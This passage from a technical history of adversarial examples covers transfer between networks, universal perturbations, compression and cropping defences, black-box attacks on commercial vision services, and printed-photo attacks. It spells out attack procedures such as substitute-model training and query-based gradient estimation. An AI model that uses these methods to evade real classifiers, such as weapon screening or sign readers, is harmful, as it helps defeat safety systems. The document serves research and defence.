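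The search method probably explains the difference. It looks for the smallest change that makes the target network misclassify the image, so it ends just past that network's decision boundary. A second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly, but a larger step in the same direction crosses that boundary too. An attacker has no reason to use the smallest change, so the results for enlarged changes are a better guide to the security question. However, those results came from small networks without the convolutional layers that image classifiers such as AlexNet use.

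Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different models also make the same mistakes. They altered digits to fool a deep network, then gave the ones that succeeded to a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network 16.0%. Part of this gap arises because the models have different error rates. Among the digits each model misread, the linear classifier agreed with the deep network on 84.6%, and the radial basis function network on 54.3%.

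If each model picked at random among the nine wrong labels, they would agree about 11% of the time. They would agree more often if their errors clustered on a few labels, but probably not the observed 84.6% of the time. The team took the agreement as support for its linear explanation of transfer, but conceded that the explanation does not account for every shared mistake.

If adversarial examples came from the quirks of single networks, averaging many networks should cancel them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks to recognize digits, varying only random choices such as the starting weights, and averaged their outputs. When they altered each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, calculating the changes from only one network, the group misclassified 87.9% of the digits. Perturbations designed against the whole group raised this to 91.1%. The twelve networks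 shared a design and a training set, which makes transfer easier than between the networks trained on separate halves of the data in the 2013 test, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of single networks.

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, November 2015) tested three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on 50,000 large photographs. The team counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The networks scored between 78% and 87% on unaltered photographs. Perturbations that were at most slightly visible reduced this to between 10% and 20% when computed for the network under test, and to between 40% and 60% in the worst case when computed for one of the other networks. The perturbations therefore transferred between networks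 but did much less damage to networks they were not computed for, and the team suggested that ImageNet networks differ from one another more than digit networks do. The team roughly estimated the limit on visibility by looking at a few hundred altered pictures.

The 10% to 20% that remained also qualifies the 2013 report that an adversarial image could be made from every sample. Luo and colleagues found that for some photographs, no nearly invisible change produced an adversarial image. Their test, however, required pushing the right label out of the top five, which is harder than changing the top label.

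*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, reports that Papernot and colleagues found transfer even between neural networks and older methods such as decision trees and support vector machines. It also cites a counter-example from Tramèr and colleagues, who argued that transfer might not be an inherent property of deep networks, and it lists no case of transfer between different tasks, such as from naming an object to outlining it. Transfer was therefore common but varied with the models and the size of the change. It undermined Lipton's objection that an attacker needs the target network, at least in experiments where one team had both networks.

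### Isolated points or broad regions

The comparison with the rational numbers implies that each adversarial image is a single point surrounded by correctly classified images. Tabacof and Valle (2015) explained in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that isolated adversarial images, or ones in very thin pockets, would be much less worrying in practice than ones that fill large regions.

Two researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil tested whether adversarial images were isolated points by adding random noise to them. If an image were isolated, almost any disturbance would restore the correct label. The researchers used a linear digit classifier, a deep digit network, and OverFeat, which came fourth in the classification part of the 2013 ImageNet contest. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images with a version of the 2013 search. They then drew 100 random noise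 patterns at each of a range of strengths, with a variance between one thirty-second and thirty-two times that of the adversarial perturbation.

The adversarial images mostly kept their wrong labels under mild noise. Removing the wrong labels from all of them took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them, especially with OverFeat. With that network, nearly every image either kept its wrong label under all the noise patterns or lost it under all of them. The images also varied greatly in how much noise they withstood, so an average hides those that lost their wrong labels under slight noise. The OverFeat test used only 25 photographs from five categories, each with five target labels.

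The test is evidence that adversarial images are not isolated points, but it is weaker evidence of how large their regions are. Tabacof and Valle found that the original photographs were even more stable under random noise than the adversarial images, yet a tiny change to each photograph could produce an adversarial image. Random noise rarely moves an image in the direction that would change its classification, so an image can keep its classification under noise and still lie close to a boundary. Their results on digits also complicated the explanation that linearity causes adversarial images, because the linear classifier seemed no easier to mislead than the deep network.

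Stronger evidence came in October 2016 from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. All the earlier methods computed a new perturbation for each picture. This team looked for a single perturbation that would change the network's answer on most pictures. It wrote the goal as two conditions on a perturbation v:

> ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

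Here k(x) is the label the network gives picture x, and ξ limits the size of the perturbation. P is the probability over natural pictures, and δ is the share of pictures on which the perturbation may fail.

The algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. When the current perturbation doesn't change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the picture across a boundary, adds it to the perturbation, and shrinks the perturbation if its size exceeds ξ. It repeats the pass until the perturbation changes the labels of enough of the pictures.

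"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 training pictures, ten per category, changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding the perturbation to 50,000 pictures not used to compute it changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. These figures include pictures that the network had already labelled wrongly, so the number of new errors is somewhat smaller. In a comparison on one network with a different measure of size, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same length changed 10%.

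A perturbation computed from 500 pictures, fewer than one per category, still changed more than 30% of the labels GoogLeNet gave to new pictures. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for. One computed for the VGG-19 network changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by each of the other five networks. The lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%.

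Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to similarities in the network's decision boundaries around different pictures. For each of many pictures, they calculated the direction of the shortest route to a wrong label. If those directions were unrelated, no single perturbation could work much better than noise. But the directions lay mostly within a small set of dimensions. A perturbation picked at random from the 100 most important of these dimensions changed nearly 38% of labels, against 10% for one picked at random from the whole space. The adversarial directions are therefore shared across most pictures, which is strong evidence against the claim that they are accidents near particular images.

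Retraining reduced the effect only a little. The team retrained one network on pictures that carried universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against it. The share of pictures whose labels the perturbation changed fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. It rose to 80.0% after a second round, and further rounds did no better than the first.

### Saving, cropping and compressing

The panda is the best-known adversarial image whose effect ordinary handling might destroy. A standard image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and anything finer is lost. Goodfellow and colleagues worked near this limit because a classifier should not react to differences that the camera or file format would discard. If it does, that is a fault in the classifier.

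"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" changed each of the panda image's input values by 0.007, which, according to its caption, matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's number scale. This does not quite agree with Goodfellow's later caption, because rounding when the image is saved would remove only a change of less than half a step.

Some adversarial changes are large enough to save in an image file, even if the panda's was not. Carlini and Wagner reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (August 2016) that they could make Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Such a change moves a stored value by one step, so an uncompressed file can hold it exactly.

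#### Cropping

Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether cropping a picture would defeat the perturbation. They gave the networks only part of the altered photograph, enlarged to the usual input size, and called this a foveation, after the fovea, the part of the eye that sees fine detail. Perturbations from the 2013 search reduced AlexNet's top-five accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping the altered photographs to the object restored it to 78.0%. GoogLeNet recovered from 1.0% to 83.1% and VGG from 0.6% to 82.6%, both within a few points of their normal scores.

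This crop relied on boxes that people had drawn around the objects, which a working system would not have. When a program chose three eye-catching regions instead, AlexNet reached 70.8%, and the two other networks did better.

The team accounted for the recovery with a modified form of the linear explanation. Close to a given photograph, the score for a label is roughly the sum of the object's contribution and the perturbation's. Training teaches a network to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so a crop hardly affects the object's contribution. The network has had no such training on perturbations, so when the crop shifts and stretches the perturbation, the pattern no longer lines up with what the network responds to.

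Much of this recovery occurred because the perturbations were the smallest that worked. To mislead the networks after cropping, the team had to make perturbations from the 2013 search about five times as large, and those from the fast gradient sign method five to eight times as large. When the team gave every photograph a perturbation of the same nearly invisible size, cropping improved accuracy by 30% to 40% but did not fully restore it.

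#### JPEG compression

ImageNet consists of JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that a network trained on ImageNet therefore learns only from compressed images. They thought a perturbation would probably take a picture outside the set of JPEG images, and that compressing it again might bring it back.

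Three researchers tested whether compressing adversarial images restored a network's accuracy, using OverFeat and the fast gradient sign method at three strengths, numbered 1, 5 and 10. The network labelled 58% of unaltered pictures correctly. The weakest perturbation reduced this to 23%, and compression at a common quality setting brought it back to 48%. Compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26% at strength 5, and from 9% to 17% at strength 10. The researchers concluded that compression is "far from a solution". They described even the strongest perturbations as barely visible, although in the caption to their sample pictures they called the noise apparent at the two higher strengths.

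They also checked whether random changes of the same size would have worked as well. They took the changes that compression had made to each altered picture, shuffled them at random among the pixels, and added them to the altered picture. Accuracy fell to 7%, from the 23% that the attack alone had left, so the recovery depended on where compression makes its changes. The team could not explain why, but *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the benefit mainly to the loss of high-frequency content, the rapid variation from pixel to pixel. It also found that a newer format, JPEG2000, protected better than JPEG, especially under heavy compression.

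#### Scanning and preprocessing

The strongest statement of doubt in 2016 came from a laboratory at the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) started from the example of a forged bank cheque with a digit altered so that the bank's software would misread it. The software reads a scan of the cheque, so they printed and scanned a picture to see how the process changed it, then simulated those changes on a computer.

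One test used 10,000 MNIST digits, altered by the fast gradient sign method, that all fooled the network. Adding a little noise restored the right answer for 28% of them, a slight blur for 59%, and a shift of one pixel for 65%. Cropping one pixel from each dimension and resizing the image restored 78%, and all four changes together restored 80%. Adding up the network's answers for five slightly different crops, as many contest entries already did, restored 91%.

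The most effective step was binarisation, which turns every pixel either black or white and is routine in software that reads handwriting. After binarisation, the network classified 99.2% of the altered digits correctly, as good as its score on ordinary digits. Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

The argument is strong for this one kind of input because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white already. Binarisation therefore erases any change smaller than about half the range between them, and an attacker would have to make larger changes, which a person could see. Graese and colleagues recognised that binarisation might not remove a different kind of noise that Papernot and colleagues had used. They expected the noise removal common in document software to deal with most of it, but did not test this.

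The conclusion does not extend to photographs, which would lose most of their content if every pixel became black or white. The paper's introduction mentions driverless cars, but all its experiments are on digits.

It was also easy to get the network to read the altered digits correctly, because the researchers who made them had raised the strength of the attack on each digit only until the network first gave a wrong answer. When Graese and colleagues retrained the network on slightly distorted digits, which moved its boundaries a little, it read 56.9% of the altered ones correctly with no processing. The weakness of the attacks may be why the Graese group's result for five crops looks so different from Goodfellow's report that averaging over several views of a picture had not helped, though he gave no figures.

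### Attackers who allow for the processing

The digits in Graese's tests and the photographs in Dziugaite's came from attacks that did not account for the later processing. An attacker who knows that a system crops or resizes its images can include those steps in the calculation, because backpropagation works through them as it does through a network layer. JPEG compression is harder to include because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs an approximation.

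Luo and colleagues tried a limited version of this attack, computing the perturbation on the cropped object instead of the whole photograph. Top-five accuracy on the crop fell to 1.8–3.1%, so cropping did not protect against an attacker who knew which crop to expect. When they shifted the crop slightly or put the object back into its full photograph, accuracy recovered to 75–84%. They argued that a defender can always choose a different crop after the attacker has finished, but cannot retrain the network at that stage.

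Cropping lets the defender act after the attacker, but this helps only against a perturbation computed for one fixed crop. An attacker could instead look for a perturbation that works across many crops, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found one that works across many pictures. Luo and colleagues did not test such an attack, and a perturbation that had to work across many crops might be more visible.

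According to Dziugaite and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio in 2014 used an autoencoder to remove perturbations from a picture before it reached the classifier. The autoencoder removed them well, but when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, the combination was even less robust than the classifier alone.

Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network transferred to one retrained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist them. They argued that anyone proposing a defence must show that it stops transfer. The cropping, compression and scanning studies did not test their remedies against strong examples made on another network, which an attacker without access to the target would probably use.

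## Attacks on commercial services without access to the model

Companies that sell image recognition online let customers submit pictures and see the results, but not the model. Lipton had argued that without the model nobody could alter a picture precisely enough to mislead it, and Goodfellow had answered that attackers could build a model of their own. Neither had tested this on someone else's service, but by the end of 2017 three groups of researchers had done so.

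### What an attacker wants and knows

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) laid the groundwork for these attacks by setting out a threat model for deep networks. It ranked attackers by what they want and by what they know. The least ambitious attacker only wants to lower the network's confidence. Others want any wrong label, or want an input of any kind that gets a chosen label, as with Nguyen's fooling images. The most ambitious goal is to take a particular input and make the network give it a particular wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they altered images so that a network labelled them ostriches.

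The team listed five levels of knowledge, roughly from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

- the training data and the whole network, including its weights;
- the network and its weights, but not the training data;
- data similar to the training data, but not the network;
- an "oracle", meaning that the attacker can submit inputs of his choice and see the answers, perhaps only a limited number of times;
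- a collection of past inputs and answers, with no way to submit new ones.

The last two levels have counterparts in code-breaking, where it matters a great deal whether the code-breaker can choose the messages that the other side enciphers. Lipton's spammer has an oracle because he can test which messages a filter stops.

The attack in the 2015 paper assumed the second level, so it did not yet answer Lipton. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the program calculates how brightening each pixel would change each of the ten outputs. It picks the pair of pixels that most raises the target digit's score while lowering the combined score of the others, and sets both to full brightness. It then recalculates and repeats until the network reads the target digit or the program has changed 14.5% of the pixels. The team tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into each of the nine others. Of the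 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the image, or 32 of 784 pixels.

The 4% figure is the share of pixels changed, not the size of each change. The attack set every chosen pixel to its maximum value, so the altered digits have bright speckles that people can see, unlike the changes to the ostrich pictures. In a small test, participants recruited online still read about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack changed no more than about 14% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues noted that researchers had yet to study most of the types of attacker they had listed.

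### Training an imitation of the target

Three months later members of the same team, now with Goodfellow as a co-author, took up the attacker who has only an oracle. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, allowed this attacker to see the label that the target gives each input, but not the scores behind it. The attack trains a substitute model to imitate the target, in these steps:

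1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each old one, send the new images to the target for labels, and train the substitute again on the enlarged set.
5. After several rounds, apply the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and send the resulting images to the target.

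The fourth step decides which questions the attacker asks. The researchers wrote it as follows:

> S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

Here S_ρ is the set of images in round ρ, and Õ(x) is the label the target gives image x. J_F(x)[Õ(x)] lists how strongly the substitute's score for that label depends on each pixel, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. Each new image is an old one with every pixel moved by λ = 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for its label. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels for the new images help to locate the boundaries between categories. The researchers had first tried picking new images with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn.

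The attack can work with an inaccurate substitute, as long as the substitute's decision boundaries lie close to the target's. It still worked when the first substitute, after six rounds of training, classified only 81.20% of ordinary test digits correctly. Each round doubles the training set, so an attacker who starts with 100 images has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

The researchers tried the attack on three services that trained a classifier on data a customer uploaded. At MetaMind they uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, waited 36 hours for training, and could then send images and receive labels. They never saw the network's design, weights or training procedure. They also uploaded the digits to Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction service. To test each attack, they altered the 10,000 MNIST test digits, changing each pixel by up to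 30% of the range from black to white.

| Service | Unaltered digits misread | Substitute | Queries | Altered digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 5% | Deep network, started from 150 MNIST test digits | 6,400 stated; 9,600 by doubling | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 5% | Deep network, started from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 8% | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
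| Google Cloud Prediction | 8% | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

These figures are from the final version, which appeared at a conference in April 2017. The Amazon and Google results match those in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, which Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow posted in May 2016. Papernot and colleagues report 6,400 queries to MetaMind, which is 100 images doubled six times, but the run that produced the 84.24% figure began with 150 images, and six doublings of 150 make 9,600.

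The substitutes and the numbers of queries differed among the three services, so the percentages do not show which service was weakest. After 6,400 queries with a deep network as substitute, Google's model misread 97.17% of the altered digits, slightly more than Amazon's at 96.78%. The researchers also found a procedure that needed fewer queries. It extended only a random sample of the images in later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the step. With 2,000 queries, it made Google's model misread up to 97.72%. Amazon's documentation suggested that its model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which was also the kind of substitute used against it.

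Copying the target exactly would take far more queries. According to the final version, Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 weights of one small network. The 2,000 queries here were used to train substitutes with more than 100,000 weights, which imitate the target without reproducing it. An attacker can then use such a substitute to produce any number of altered images without further queries.

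### How far the digit results reach

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the strength of the change. In a test on a network that the researchers trained themselves, altered digits misled the network 22.35% of the time at a strength of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. People can read a digit at 0.3, but they can also see a grey haze over it. Turning every pixel black or white, as Graese proposed, should remove most of a change that size, and Papernot and colleagues did not test their attack against such processing.

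The attacker also had little control over the result. As the alterations grew stronger, MetaMind's network classified most altered digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit. That would be enough for someone who only wants a system to fail, but someone forging the amount on a cheque needs a particular digit.

Training on continually remade altered digits, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, held up in the researchers' tests only when the training changes were large enough. With training changes of strength 0.15, a digit network still misread 71.25% of digits altered at 0.4 in a substitute attack. With training changes of 0.3, it misread 1.31% when the attack also used 0.3, and 10.30% at 0.4. Defensive distillation did much worse. It blocked the fast gradient sign method applied directly to the protected network, but it did not stop images made on a substitute. The researchers called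 this gradient masking, meaning that a defence hides the direction an attacker needs without removing the weakness. Google's service could not remake altered digits during training, so the researchers could only add a large batch of them occasionally, and the resulting model misread every altered digit.

The targets were also weaker than "commercial" suggests. Amazon's model misclassified about 8% of ordinary digits, while the two-layer networks that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013 misclassified under 2%. The researchers supplied the training data, the companies supplied the hidden training procedure, and nobody but the researchers used the trained models. They told all three companies about the attack and wrote that "no damage was caused", because the models belonged to the researchers' own accounts.

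The attack did not use the uploaded digits, but its 150 starting images came from the same collection. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the success rate fell only from 84.24% to 78.72%. This makes it unlikely that the attack depended on having data like the target's, at least for digits, which anyone can draw. The only test with more complex images used 43 kinds of German traffic sign, at 32 by 32 pixels, against a network that the researchers had trained themselves. At a strength of 0.3, the network misread between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs.

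So Lipton was wrong that an attacker needs the model, or even the training data, to mislead a classifier on a company's servers. It was still unclear whether the same approach would work on a service trained on the company's own photographs.

### Photographs and the Clarifai service

In November 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues described an attack on Clarifai, a company that labels photographs, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They did not know Clarifai's model, training data or list of possible labels. They built the attack without querying the service, by making the images on public ImageNet networks and relying on transfer. They pointed out that in the study by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker had chosen both the training and the test data, and the datasets were small.

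They first measured transfer among five such networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Changes with a typical size below 2 on the scale of 0 to 255 misled the network they were computed for but transferred poorly. The team therefore raised the typical size to about 23. The other networks then correctly labelled 5% to 39% of the altered photographs, depending on the pair of networks, so most of the photographs misled them too.

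When Liu and colleagues altered a photograph so that one network would give it a chosen wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. They guessed that an image that misleads several networks at once is more likely to mislead another. They optimised each image against four networks and tried it on the fifth, which gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time. These images needed a larger change, of about 30. The team also found that the directions in which the networks are most easily misled were almost unrelated to one another, which fits badly with Goodfellow's explanation that adversarial images transfer because networks learn similar weights.

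The team then sent Clarifai the 100 original photographs, which it labelled correctly, and 400 altered ones. Half of the altered photographs were meant to get any wrong label, and the team reports only that most of them did. The other half were meant to get a specific label chosen by the team. Of the 100 made using a single network, 57% got labels unrelated to the picture and 2% got labels close to the chosen one. For the 100 made using four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labelled a viaduct "window" and "wall" when the chosen label was "window screen", and it labelled rose hips "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" when the chosen label was "stupa", a Buddhist shrine.

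Because Clarifai uses its own vocabulary, someone had to judge which labels counted as close, and the team says that the figures rest on a "subjective measure". Eighteen images out of a hundred is also a small number. The test included no photographs with random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how many errors came merely from damage to the picture. On the public networks, however, such noise did far less harm than the designed changes.

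The photographs that misled Clarifai were visibly altered. The changes were roughly 10 to 18 times as large as those in the ostrich panel of 2013, which averaged about 1.7 on the scale of 0 to 255. Even so, the attackers had used only public networks to mislead a model that a company had trained for its own customers.

### Estimating the direction from the answers

Karpathy had suggested in 2015 that an attacker could do without a similar model by changing pixels slightly and watching the scores, but this takes a large number of queries. A 299 by 299 pixel image has 268,203 colour values, so testing each one slightly higher and slightly lower takes 536,406 queries for a single step.

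Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, four MIT students, cut this number by adding noise to the whole picture at once. They estimated the direction with the formula

> g ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

where x is the picture, F is the score for the label the attacker wants, each δᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ is the strength of the noise and n is the number of queries. Patterns that raise the score count for more in the sum, so the total points roughly the way the attacker wants to go. For every pattern the program also tries its exact opposite, which makes the estimate steadier.

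On a public ImageNet network, the method produced a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 photographs while changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The revised paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), gives a median of 11,550 queries per photograph for this attack. An attacker who saw only the top label and its score succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the network returned only a label, the researchers replaced the score with a measure of how often the label stayed the same when random noise was added, which raised the median to 2.7 million queries.

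The commercial target was Google Cloud Vision, a different service from the Google one that Papernot and colleagues studied. Customers train the older service on their own data, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on its own pictures and offers it ready-made. Cloud Vision returns a varying number of labels with confidence scores that are not probabilities, and Google does not publish the full set of labels.

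An attacker who wants Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers "dog" has no score to improve at first, because "dog" is not on the list of labels for the original photograph. The students therefore started from a photograph of a dog and moved it in stages toward the skiers, adjusting the picture after each stage to keep "dog" on the list and its score high. The result looked like the skiers, and no colour value differed from the original skiers photograph by more than a tenth of its range. Cloud Vision labelled the final picture "dog" with a score of 91% and "dog like mammal" with 87%, followed by "snow" with 84% and "winter" with 67%.

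In the 2017 version, the students also altered a photograph of a rifle. The program lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels, and Cloud Vision stopped returning the original labels. This example is closer to what an attacker might want, because a service that screens pictures for weapons would miss the rifle.

The evidence on Cloud Vision consists of these two pictures, with no success rate. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries for one image. By comparison, 800 queries had been enough to train a substitute model that was used to attack 10,000 digit images. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At such prices 20,000 queries would cost less than $50, which would not deter many attackers, though a provider might notice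 the traffic or limit its rate.

The students wrote in 2017 that theirs was the first attack with a chosen label on a commercially deployed system in the "partial information setting", where the attacker sees only part of the model's output. The qualification matters because Liu's group had obtained some chosen labels from Clarifai a year earlier. The new attack was more reliable, since an attacker who could make enough queries no longer had to hope that an image would transfer from another model.

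### How the authors stated their purpose

Szegedy and colleagues had presented their altered photographs as a surprising fact about what networks learn, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain that fact and use it in training. The 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues opens with people who would benefit from a wrong answer, such as those who send spam, try to get indecent pictures past a filter, or alter a stop sign so that a driverless car does not stop. The researchers add that such attacks on older kinds of classifier were already happening.

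By 2016 the definition of adversarial examples had come to include malicious intent. The abstract of the black-box study calls them "malicious inputs modified to yield erroneous model outputs", while the 2013 definition did not involve malice. Liu and colleagues are more restrained. They warn of severe consequences for uses such as autonomous driving, but much of their paper is about the geometry of the networks. The MIT students mention "potential exploitation" and spend most of their effort on the restrictions a real service imposes.

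New people account for part of the change. Several of Papernot's co-authors came from security research, and the US Army paid for some of the work. But Goodfellow co-wrote the papers of 2013 and 2014 as well as the black-box study, so the same person could present the effect with or without the security framing. Papernot and his co-authors stated the security motive in November 2015, when their own attack still needed the network's weights. The later experiments on MetaMind, Amazon and Google gave them evidence for a view they already held, so any opinions the experiments changed must have been other people's.

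The examples in the papers' introductions also go further than the experiments. The first page of the final version of the black-box study shows two pictures of a stop sign, one altered so that a network reads it as a yield sign. The researchers had trained that network themselves and altered the image file. They acknowledged that misleading a car this way would require changing the sign on the street so that the car's picture of it changed too. They thought stickers or paint might work, citing 2016 experiments with printed photographs and spectacle frames.

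## Attacks through cameras and microphones

In Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* (2016), Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, questioned whether anyone would attack a driverless car with an adversarial example. Researchers had suggested that an attacker could either slip an altered image into the car's vision system or put the alteration on a real road sign. Bishop answered that someone who already controls what the camera sends has no need for subtlety. "You can just show it a stop sign," she said. She also doubted that the low-resolution cameras in driverless cars could make out slight distortions on a real sign.

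Her point about the camera feed hardly applies to attacks on online services such as MetaMind and Clarifai, whose customers send in their own files. But a car, a door camera or a voice assistant takes its input from its surroundings, and an outsider can change only those surroundings. In early 2016 nobody had shown that a barely visible change to a picture would still mislead a network once a camera had captured the picture. Two teams tested attacks on cameras that year, and a third tested attacks on smartphone microphones.

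### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered ImageNet photographs to mislead Inception v3, a public network whose weights they had. They printed the altered photographs beside the originals on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone, and gave these new photographs to the same network. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, pointed it roughly straight at the page, and did not carefully control the distance or angle.

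The team compared three ways of altering a picture:

- The fast gradient sign method takes its single step at the full permitted size, ε.
- The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of the same kind, moving each value by 1 at a time and recalculating the direction after each step. It never lets a value stray more than ε from the original.
- The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but toward the label that the network considers least likely for the picture. It might turn a dog into an airplane, whereas the other two methods might only turn one breed of sled dog into another.

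On the scale of 0 to 255, the team kept ε at 16 or below for the printed pictures, because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if at all. To measure how many attacks the printing and photographing undid, the team defined a destruction rate:

> d = (altered pictures mislabelled as files but labelled correctly as photographs) / (altered pictures mislabelled as files)

The rate counts only pictures whose originals the network labelled correctly. Each test used 102 pictures. The team chose them at random for the "average" tests. For the "prefiltered" tests, it chose pictures for which the network was right about the original and wrong about the altered file, with at least 80% confidence. An attacker free to pick the picture would choose in the same way.

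| Method and ε | Unaltered pictures, photographed: correct | Altered files: correct | Altered pictures, photographed: correct | Destruction rate, average | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast, 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative, 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
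| Least-likely class, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class, 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The least-likely class method fooled the network most often with files and least often with photographs. With ε at 16, the network correctly classified only 1% of the altered files, but 60% of the photographs of the same pictures. The fast method was much weaker on files but lost almost none of its effect when the pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods find subtler patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy. In the prefiltered tests, the iterative attacks that had fooled the network most confidently as files survived less often than randomly chosen ones, which supports this explanation.

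The team also simulated parts of the process on 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, but no transformation undid all of them.

According to the team, an attacker using the fast method with ε at 16 could expect the network to mislabel about two thirds of the photographs. The network also mislabelled a fifth of the photographs of unaltered prints, so the alteration accounts for roughly 43 percentage points. For the least-likely class method, it accounts for 11 points with ε at 16 and 3 points with ε at 2. Bishop's doubt about slight distortions was therefore largely right for the finest changes but wrong for coarser ones, which most people would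 also hardly notice.

The test conditions helped the attack in one way. Each sheet had QR codes in its corners, which a program used to straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. A car's camera would have no such codes to help it line up a road sign. The program discarded photographs in which it could not find the codes, which removed at most 10% of the pictures in any test. However, Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their pictures to the printer and camera, so they regarded their success rates as a lower limit on what a specialised attack could achieve.

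They also credited the researcher Dileep George with noticing, in less systematic tests, that fooling images still worked when photographed. A later version of the paper added a small black-box demonstration, in which the team held several printed pictures up to a phone app that ran a different network. The app went from the right label to a wrong one, but the paper gives no success rate.

Lindsey Kuper, a computer scientist who worked on programming languages, assessed the experiment in late September 2016 in *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*. She was delighted that it used an ordinary office printer and an ordinary phone, but she doubted that a real attacker could do the same. All three methods for making the images need the network's weights. The best evidence she knew of that such images transfer between networks was the low rate that Szegedy and colleagues had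 found between networks trained on separate halves of the digit data. She thought many attackers would be happy with that rate, but that anyone attacking a commercial sign reader would struggle to find training pictures as similar to the company's as the two halves of the digit data were to each other.

Kuper also asked whether a photographed image kept the same wrong label that the digital file had received. An attacker who wants a particular mistake needs to know this, but the answer is not in the paper. It matters most for the least-likely class method, the only one of the three that aims at a chosen label, and the one whose images fooled the classifier least often after being photographed.

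In an update on 15 November, Kuper remarked that her post had become obsolete in little more than a month. Readers had pointed her to the black-box attacks of Papernot and colleagues and to the work of Liu and colleagues on larger networks, and she had learned of an "astonishing" attack on face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Hers is one opinion, but it is a rare record of someone without a stake in the question moving toward seeing adversarial images as a security threat, in response to demonstrations of black-box and physical-world attacks.

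### Printed spectacle frames

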